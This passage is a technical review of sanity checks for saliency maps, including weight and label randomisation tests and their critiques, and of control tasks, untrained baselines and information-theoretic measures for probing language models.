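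Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with four measures, each of which equals 1 for identical maps. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels. One kept the sign of each pixel's score, so that evidence for the class ranked above evidence against it, and the other used absolute values. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of local edges. For a low reference value, they compared real maps with random noise, and the averages were within 0.005 of zero. This benchmark is lenient. Two maps of the same photograph might resemble each other simply because both resemble the photograph, which noise does not.

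The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed in any architecture or dataset. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same architecture with completely random weights.

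Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. The outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers were randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the edge measure also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### When the input dominates

A network with two input pixels and no hidden layers can reproduce this result. Its output is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose the first pixel is bright, with a value of 100, and the second is nearly black, with a value of 1. With a black baseline, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients both give the pixels the scores $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$.

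| | Trained network | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the gradient map) | 0.5 and 0.4 | −0.3 and 0.6 |
| Weight times pixel value | 50 and 0.4 | −30 and 0.6 |
| Share of the total, ignoring signs | 99.2% and 0.8% | 98.0% and 2.0% |

A map that shows only absolute values looks almost the same for both networks, yet it is correct for each. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the trained network's output by 50 and raises the random network's output by 30, while blacking out the second changes either output by less than 1. The first pixel dominates both outputs because it is much brighter.

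The signed ranking, however, is reversed, because the first pixel has the higher score in the trained network and the lower score in the random one. If both random weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the bright pixel keeps the larger absolute score unless its weight is less than a hundredth the size of the other, which happens about 0.6% of the time. Its score is equally likely to be positive or negative, so over many random networks the signed rank correlation averages zero while the absolute one stays close to 1.

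Handwritten digits are an extreme case because their background is exactly zero. Zero times any weight is zero, so the digit's shape appears in every network's map. Adebayo and colleagues reproduced the effect without a network by multiplying one image by two different random vectors. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) describes the two products as visually quite similar and gives this as the reason gradient-times-input fails.

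Whether the failure is a defect depends on what the map is claimed to show. A random network meets the no-effect condition for claims about what the network learned in training, but not for claims about which pixels influenced the output, because pixels influence a random network's output too. Someone who wants to know how much each pixel contributed can therefore accept the two maps in the example, while someone who wants to know what the network learned should look at the signs, or at the gradient without the multiplication.

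### Permuting the training labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, although the networks could only guess on new images. They then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the real labels, using the same test images for both.

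The results for randomised labels resembled those for random weights. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. Many signs changed in the integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations. In their medical example, a map that stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random explains nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

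That conclusion is sound but narrower than it may appear. A network that has memorised a random label for a particular image of a "3" still has to recognise that image, and it can only do so from the strokes. A map that highlights the strokes may therefore be correct both for this network and for one trained on the true labels. The map doesn't show what distinguishes a 3 from other digits, since the network trained on random labels never learned that.

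A change in the map is also ambiguous, because two networks trained on the same correct labels may have different maps if they started from different random weights. To attribute a change to the labels, a researcher would need to know how much the maps of two such networks differ.

### Edges and recovered images

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model or training data. The maps closely resembled this output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the object in a photograph, so a person who expects to see the object will find the map convincing.

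Part of the resemblance comes from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one $3 \times 3$ filter and a ReLU, then sums over the image. A pixel's gradient there depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

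For Guided Backpropagation there is a fuller explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a random network with enough filters the method approximately returns the input image. They considered one layer of random filters $w_i$, applied to overlapping patches $y_j$ of the image, followed by a ReLU and a layer of random weights $V_{ij,k}$ leading to class $k$. The Guided Backpropagation map is then

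$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_j D_j^{T} \sum_i \max(V_{ij,k}, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0],$$

where $D_j^T$ puts a patch back in its place in the image and $Z_k$ rescales the result.

1. For each patch, the inner sum includes only filters that respond to it, which are those with $w_i \cdot y_j > 0$. All of these lean towards the patch, but in every other direction they are as likely to point one way as the other. In the average, the other directions cancel and only the patch remains. If the weights have standard deviation $c$, the average of $w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]$ is $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, y_j/\lVert y_j\rVert$.
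2. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative $V_{ij,k}$, so each patch gets a positive coefficient on average. Putting the patches back in their places gives a picture of the input. Nothing in this argument depends on the class.
3. The plain gradient keeps the negative $V_{ij,k}$ as well. They cancel the positive ones on average, and what remains is noise.

Larger patches require more filters, and convolutional networks use small patches. Nie and colleagues obtained a recognisable cat from a random network with 256 filters covering $7 \times 7$ pixels in three colours. A network in which each of 4,096 hidden units received the whole image produced only noise.

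Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image in a trained network. Trained filters respond to edges and certain other patterns, so plain patches drop out and the map looks like a cleaned-up drawing. The class still has little influence on the map. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed significantly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also compared maps for randomly chosen pairs of classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the gradient maps differed much more than the Guided Backpropagation maps.

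Under this theory, Guided Backpropagation still depends partly on the weights. Applied to the deep network VGG-16, it returned every fine detail of the photograph when the weights were random, but only some patches when they were trained. The trained convolutional layers caused this difference, and randomising the layers above them had almost no effect. A cascade that starts at the output must therefore reach far down the network before a Guided Backpropagation map can change much.

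### Tasks that change the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) argue that the choice of data influenced the original results. In MNIST, and to a large extent in ImageNet, each picture contains one centred object, which determines the label. A random network may respond to the object because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. Similar maps could then be correct for both networks, so the similarity would not be evidence against the method.

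They designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should look different from the map for a random network. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which digits were damaged. On a complete digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. Next they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object that mattered for its task.

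The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where the label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy, and its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from a network trained on ImageNet but not on this task highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients performed just as well as Guided Backpropagation.

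Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses. They propose measuring the effect of training on the map $E$ across many tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big]\Pr(t \mid x),$$

where $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one. But a researcher who holds the image fixed and swaps the networks by hand has arguably removed the confounding already. What remains is an effect that varies from task to task, large for the espresso and nearly zero for ordinary digits. In either description, one failed test on ImageNet does not show that a method ignores the weights everywhere.

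Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute a claim of complete independence. The examples are also compatible with the theory of partial recovery, which predicts that a Guided Backpropagation map hardly changes when it is computed for a different class on the same network. But Yona and Greenfeld changed the network, including the convolutional layers that determine which patches get through.

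### Text and object detectors

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the input by computing integrated gradients with and without the factor $x - \bar{x}$. In the image network Inception, maps without the factor looked random once the cascading randomisation had reached the third layer, while maps with it still showed the picture. The SSIM between the maps without the factor and the original was almost half that of the maps with it.

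The researchers had trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. In this model, both versions changed as soon as they randomised the first layer. Integrated gradients gives a score to every number that represents a token, and the researchers added these scores to get one per token. Positive and negative scores cancel in that sum, so little of the input's own pattern is left.

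Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation in text than in images. However, their main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. When they computed rank correlations for both, the typical value fell to nearly zero in images as well as in text, so the contrast may be partly due to the choice of measure. They recommend comparing maps with and without the input factor, which takes little computation and would have revealed the problem in the two-pixel example.

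Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that the scores depended more on the network than on the method. They tested two versions of Guided Backpropagation and two of integrated gradients on three networks that locate objects in photographs, and scored the changes in the saliency maps by eye on six criteria. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of integrated gradients scored 5. Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. The study used only 15 images, but this explanation does not depend on the sample size.

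### Noise that passes and structure that survives

A program that ignores the network and prints fresh random numbers would do extremely well on the randomisation test. Its maps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a version of this for SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

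$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a constant. If the pixels are uncorrelated, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the factor is close to zero as long as the constant is small compared with the variances. Rank correlation has a similar weakness.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks change erratically from one input to the next, much like noise. The gradient's good score may therefore reflect this noisiness as well as its dependence on the weights, and the test cannot separate the two.

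Binder and colleagues also looked at what randomisation leaves intact. When only the upper layers are randomised, the network's output for an image $x$ is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper layers. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the image, such as a smooth lake surface, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it. A correct map will therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

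Strong activations also tend to survive randomisation of later layers. Suppose every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another, and a unit in the next layer combines them using random weights. The probability that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger is at most the probability that a Cauchy variable with scale $\sqrt{n_{\text{weak}}/n_{\text{strong}}}$ exceeds $K$, where $n_{\text{weak}}$ and $n_{\text{strong}}$ are the group sizes. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this bound is about 3%. As with a bright pixel in the input, a region that strongly activates the last trained layer will probably dominate the output whatever comes after that layer.

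Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, which has these connections, and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The explanation also barely changed, as expected, because the network was still doing nearly the same thing.

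They had started from conflicting results from two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output score back through the layers, did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients in an occlusion test. The occlusion test replaces the 30 regions a map ranks highest with blurred copies, one after another, and measures how fast the network's score for the class falls.

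The occlusion test is not definitive either, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because blurred patches make the image unlike anything in the training data. Blurring also removes edges, and losing the busiest edges would probably harm most classifiers, so a method that merely finds edges might do well. An edge detector would therefore be a good negative control for the occlusion test.

Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the saliency map changes at all, and never to rank methods that pass.

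### Repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes. The first, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), addresses the noise. It averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises from the bottom layer upwards, so that no trained lower layers remain to preserve structure. With these changes, gradient methods scored noticeably worse, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18, so noise explains at most part of the original ranking.

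The second repair, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the entire network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map after randomisation, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall into the $i$-th of $B$ bins. If the entropy $\xi$ rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Higher scores are considered better, on the reasoning that a random network's output is less informative, so a good map of it should be more disordered. A random number generator scores zero because its maps are equally disordered before and after randomisation.

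Efficient MPRT ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original test's ranking. The theory of image recovery may explain why. Guided Backpropagation returns more of the photograph from a random network than from a trained one, so its maps could easily become more complex after randomisation, even though they show the photograph in both cases.

Hedström and colleagues used random maps as a control for the test itself. These maps scored consistently lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or one form of LRP ranked slightly below them.

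To measure reliability, the researchers disturbed the inputs or the weights, either slightly or severely. A reliable test should give stable results after slight disturbances and different results after severe ones, and a perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the original test never scored highest, although many of the differences were small. The best score in any combination was 0.74. The output of every method they examined changed to some degree when the weights were random, so every method, including Guided Backpropagation, passes if any change counts.

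### What a pass or a failure supports

A clear failure means that the map does not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one on the images and architecture tested. In that setting, the map is not evidence of what the network learned and cannot be used to find faults in its weights. The failure does not show that the map is wrong about which pixels influenced the output, or that the method would fail on another task. The result is convincing only if every layer was randomised, because any layers left trained may explain the similarity between the maps.

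Passing a randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing one. It shows only that the map changes when the weights do, and a random-number generator would also pass because its output differs between runs. A map that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels or look the same for every class, and a larger change does not indicate a better map.

Gupta and Arora show how directly a saliency method can be designed to pass a randomisation test. Their method computes gradient-times-input for every class and keeps a pixel only if the chosen class has the most extreme score there, either the highest positive or the lowest negative. In a random network, every class is equally likely to have the most extreme score at a pixel, so with 1,000 classes nearly every pixel is set to zero and the map is almost blank. Dropping pixels that support other classes just as strongly is reasonable, and a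 blank map suits a network with no real preference. But the method passes because of how it compares classes, so passing is little evidence that it keeps the right pixels in a trained network. Gupta and Arora themselves call for subtler and less disruptive tests.

A saliency method that fails the test with permuted training labels cannot support claims about how images relate to their labels, such as what distinguishes a healthy scan from a diseased one. A pass shows only that the map differs between two networks. To determine whether the labels caused the difference, the researcher also needs a second network trained on the correct labels.

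### The test in 2025 and 2026

The test is now a routine part of evaluating a new method. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the measures of fidelity. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) is typical in reporting it in an appendix, where the map for a photograph of a sea lion gradually turns into noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls both of Adebayo's tests necessary but not sufficient for a map to count as an explanation. They are not sufficient, but calling them necessary is too strong, because that would rule out the correct map in the two-pixel example.

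Researchers differ in which weights they randomise, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, acknowledged Binder's objections and used the result as a complementary diagnostic. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) picked ten layers at random. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tried three orders of randomisation on one network. The new map's correlation with the original was 0.92 when only the fourth layer was randomised, but 0.02 when that layer was randomised as part of a cascade from the top.

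The choice of similarity measure can also determine whether a method passes. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a method's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps with no negative values. For example, (10, 11) and (11, 10) rank their pixels in opposite orders and still score 0.995. *Playing the network backward* (2026) left out SSIM because of Binder's criticisms, but kept the rank correlation of absolute values, which a bright input inflates.

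In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) applied the original test and both repairs to GradCAM, found values at or near zero throughout, and concluded that the tests do not suit GradCAM. They treated low values as good on all three tests, although Hedström and colleagues designed Efficient MPRT so that high values are good.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, used the test to qualify its other findings. It randomised a network from the top and computed rank correlations with the original maps for 40 images from the four apple classes in its data:

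| Randomised so far | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and the four blocks below it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The study concluded that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map, and it advised interpreting SmoothGrad's success at locating diseased spots with that in mind. The caution is sensible, but the cause seems to be different. The image is the same in every row, so if its structure were responsible, the correlation should have stayed high to the end, but it fell from 0.81 to 0.32 when the weights of four more blocks were randomised. SmoothGrad seems to depend on what those blocks learned and very little on the classifier above them, much as one would expect from Binder's argument about trained lower layers.

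A better design measures how much similarity the image produces by itself. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, randomised all the weights at once with five seeds. It compared the trained model's map with the random models' maps and with the input. As controls, it compared the random models' maps with one another and with the input. In the two-pixel example, two random networks would agree about the bright pixel as often as a trained network and a random one do, so the researcher would see that the agreement came from the pixel's brightness.

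## Control tasks and untrained encoders for probes, 2018–2026

Researchers who probe language models encountered the problem of untrained networks in 2018, the year of Adebayo's tests on saliency maps. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared how much different kinds of training teach a network about grammar. They trained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update their activations after each word, on tasks such as translation and next-word prediction. They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict each word's grammatical label from its activations. For comparison, they also probed an LSTM with random weights.

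With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained network at part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags. It came within 8 points at supertagging, which uses 1,327 tags to describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

The result changed when the probes were trained on only 1% of the training sentences. The best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. The untrained network fell below every trained network, and even below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

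### How random layers preserve words

A toy network shows why random weights can do so well. Code each word as a digit, with the = 3, dog = 7 and barks = 5, and let the network have a single activation,

$$h_t = x_t + 0.1\,h_{t-1},$$

where $x_t$ is the current word's digit and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous activation. Reading "the dog barks" produces 3, then 7.3, then 5.73. The last number contains the whole sentence in reverse, although nobody trained the network. With a different weight the digits would overlap, but different sentences would still almost always produce different numbers. A real LSTM has hundreds of activations and random matrices in place of the 0.1. Different words still push its activations to different places, and recent words usually leave the strongest traces.

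A probe trained on many labelled sentences can learn which tag goes with each configuration of words. It can learn the tag only if its training data includes that configuration or a similar one, which would explain the collapse with little data. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word, out of about 1,000 candidates, from the activations at a given word. Probes on the untrained LSTM beat those on every trained network, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging cannot come from a better record of the neighbouring words.

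*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski et al., 2018) tested random encoders on ten whole-sentence probing tasks. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns text into activations. Zhang and Bowman report that these random encoders outperformed many trained ones on several tasks, including identifying a word in the sentence.

The two studies used "untrained" differently. Zhang and Bowman randomised the whole network, while Conneau and colleagues put random layers on top of word vectors already trained on a large body of text. A trained network that outperforms the fully random baseline has learned something, but possibly only in its word vectors. To show that its higher layers also learned something, it must outperform the baseline with pretrained word vectors. Because one random network is only one sample, later work fitted probes to 100 randomised copies of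 BERT.

### A task that rewards only memorisation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels. Their control task depends on the difference between a word type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token, which is one occurrence of it in a text. They gave each word type $v$ a random tag $C(v)$, drawn once and then fixed, so that every occurrence of "dog" had the same label in every sentence. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as the real ones. Grammar is no help with this task. To succeed, a probe has to recognise each word and recall its label. Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies:

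$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, using about 40,000 training sentences. These are their part-of-speech results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
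| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Because the larger probe is much better at memorising, its small gain on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in some nonlinear form. Most of the probe's size was also unnecessary, since cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, lowered selectivity slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1.

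The choice of probe was harder for a second task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, the simplest Hewitt and Liang tried, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was −0.7. The larger probe may have found real structure that the simpler one missed, and they accept that a researcher might prefer the larger one here.

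### Random by word or random by example

Giving each word type a random label is quite different from shuffling the labels across examples. Take a training set of two sentences, "the run ends" and "the dogs run":

| Token | Real tag | Random label per word type | Tags shuffled across examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun | verb |
| run | noun | determiner | determiner |
| ends | verb | noun | determiner |
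| the | determiner | noun | noun |
| dogs | noun | verb | noun |
| run | verb | determiner | verb |

A large enough probe can fit any of these columns perfectly on the six training tokens, but its accuracy on a new sentence depends on the column. Under the control task, "the" is still a noun and "dogs" is still a verb, so a probe that memorised the vocabulary gets them right. When the tags are shuffled across examples, "the" is a verb in one place and a noun in another. Nothing about a new occurrence predicts its label, so a probe of any size scores at chance.

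The control task therefore measures how well a probe can memorise words, the shortcut that worried Hewitt and Liang, and it does so on new text. The example-by-example version can reveal that capacity only on the data used to fit the probe. The survey by Barez and colleagues recommends that every probing study report a control task, but its description, random labels assigned to inputs, covers both versions.

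### What selectivity depends on

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare ELMo's two layers with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's own word vectors. These are the results for a linear probe, with the control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

| Activations | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
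| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on a network with random weights. But word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% accuracy there is probably relying on something else, which Hewitt and Liang conclude emerged in training. The comparison with an untrained network is more informative with both real-task and control-task accuracy than with either alone.

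The table also shows a problem with their statement that only the probe itself can learn a control task. The same kind of probe scored from 65.2% to 75.7%, depending on the activations it received. The activations can affect the score because each word determines its random label, and the activations record the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot encode the answers to a random task.

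Selectivity is also a subtraction, so it has the same weakness as subtracting a negative control outcome in epidemiology. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which built a control task of this kind for part-of-speech tagging, describes selectivity as isolating the linguistic knowledge encoded in the model. That is true only if memorisation adds the same amount to both scores. Suppose giving every word its most frequent tag were right for 90% of tokens. Only about 7 of the linear probe's 97.2 points would then need anything beyond word identity, yet its selectivity is 26. Selectivity can also be negative, which an amount of knowledge cannot be. For the untrained LSTM on the dependency task, it was −4.3 with a bilinear probe and −9.0 with a hidden layer. Selectivity is better suited to choosing between probes, or to warning that a probe can memorise, than to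 measuring the linguistic knowledge encoded in a network.

### Information that no encoder can add

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that probes should be simple. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag $T$ and the activations $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. No one can calculate the second term exactly. A probe $q$ gives an upper bound, its average prediction error in bits, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, so

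$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so on this definition a researcher should always use the best probe available. The definition also removes the distinction between activations that encode the property and a probe that learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the activations.

Pimentel and colleagues then prove that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the original sentence $S$.

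1. BERT computes its activations from the sentence. Processing data can lose information but never add it, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$.
2. Assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. Some function then recovers the sentence from the activations. Applying that function is also processing, so $I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;S)$.
3. Both inequalities can hold only if the two quantities are equal.

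The proof does not depend on training, because a random network satisfies the same assumption if it gives every sentence different activations, as the toy network did with 5.73. Trained activations, untrained activations and plain text then all contain the same amount of information, so measuring that amount cannot show what training achieved.

In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which keep the real tags and degrade the activations. Their control function $c$ reduces a word's activations to the identity of the word and looks up a fixed vector for it, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in the process:

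$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

They estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, and fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors without context, reduced it to 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. It was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was positive in all eleven, but no more than about 12%.

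In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was slightly negative, although the true gain cannot be. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data. The choice of word vectors had a larger effect. In Tamil, with 6,329 training words, the gain was −3.5% against fastText but +31.4% against randomly initialised vectors learned from the labelled data. In theory, fastText vectors cannot contain more information than the word's identity, yet they gave lower uncertainty than the randomly initialised vectors in all eleven languages. The estimates therefore reflect both how much information each kind of vector contains and how easily a probe can learn from it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

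They also object to control tasks directly. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the task hardly resembles language. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves it almost perfectly. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when memorising words is part of knowing a language. The first two points are correct but barely weaken the case for control tasks, because a control task only has to reward the suspected shortcut. The third overlooks that the probe may be doing the memorising. If it learned the word–tag pairs from its own labelled data, they are not evidence of what the encoder learned.

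### Counting the cost of a probe

One definition of ease of extraction was available by the time of that exchange. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In its simplest form this description length is

$$L = L(\text{probe}) - \sum_i \log_2 q(y_i \mid h_i),$$

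where the first term is the cost of describing the probe and the second is the cost of correcting its predictions of each label $y_i$ from the activations $h_i$.

Suppose a control task has 10,000 word types and 45 equally likely labels. Each random label takes $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits, to specify, so the whole assignment takes about 55,000 bits, and no rule can shorten it. Real tags follow patterns. The rule that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs covers hundreds of words. Two probes with similar accuracies can therefore have very different description lengths.

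Voita and Titov measured description length using Hewitt and Liang's data and an extended version of their code. They chose the probe with two hidden layers and default settings, which had shown low selectivity, and argue that description length does not require the same careful probe tuning. A common way to calculate it is to train the probe on growing portions of the data and add up the bits needed to encode the labels in each new portion. A property that takes many examples to learn has a longer description length, so the measure reflects the effect of training set size, which Zhang and Bowman examined by cutting the labelled data to 1%.

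Description length penalises a probe for memorising individual words, but not for relying on a simple cue that correlates with the property. If most names in a dataset start with a capital letter, for example, a probe can achieve a short description length by predicting names from capitalisation.

In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues raised the separate objection that a property can be decodable from a network even when it is irrelevant to the network's task. Neither high selectivity nor a short description length rules this out. Testing whether the network uses the property requires intervening on its activations, and directions fitted to scrambled labels can serve as a control for that intervention.

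### Controls for a particular shortcut

Some recent studies have built controls around shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the activations at each step of the written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise. They trained linear probes to predict these labels on 25 tasks for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

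They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen recovering case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes averaged 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen on questions they had not seen in training. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well simply by working out the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

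| Average AUROC | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control gives every position one random label, shared by all questions. It is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of word types, and it measures how well a probe can recognise positions and memorise their labels. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 40% of the activations at position 10 recover the answer, 40% are still labelled as recovering it after the shuffle, but those labels are assigned to random questions. A probe can beat chance on this control only by predicting each position's success rate.

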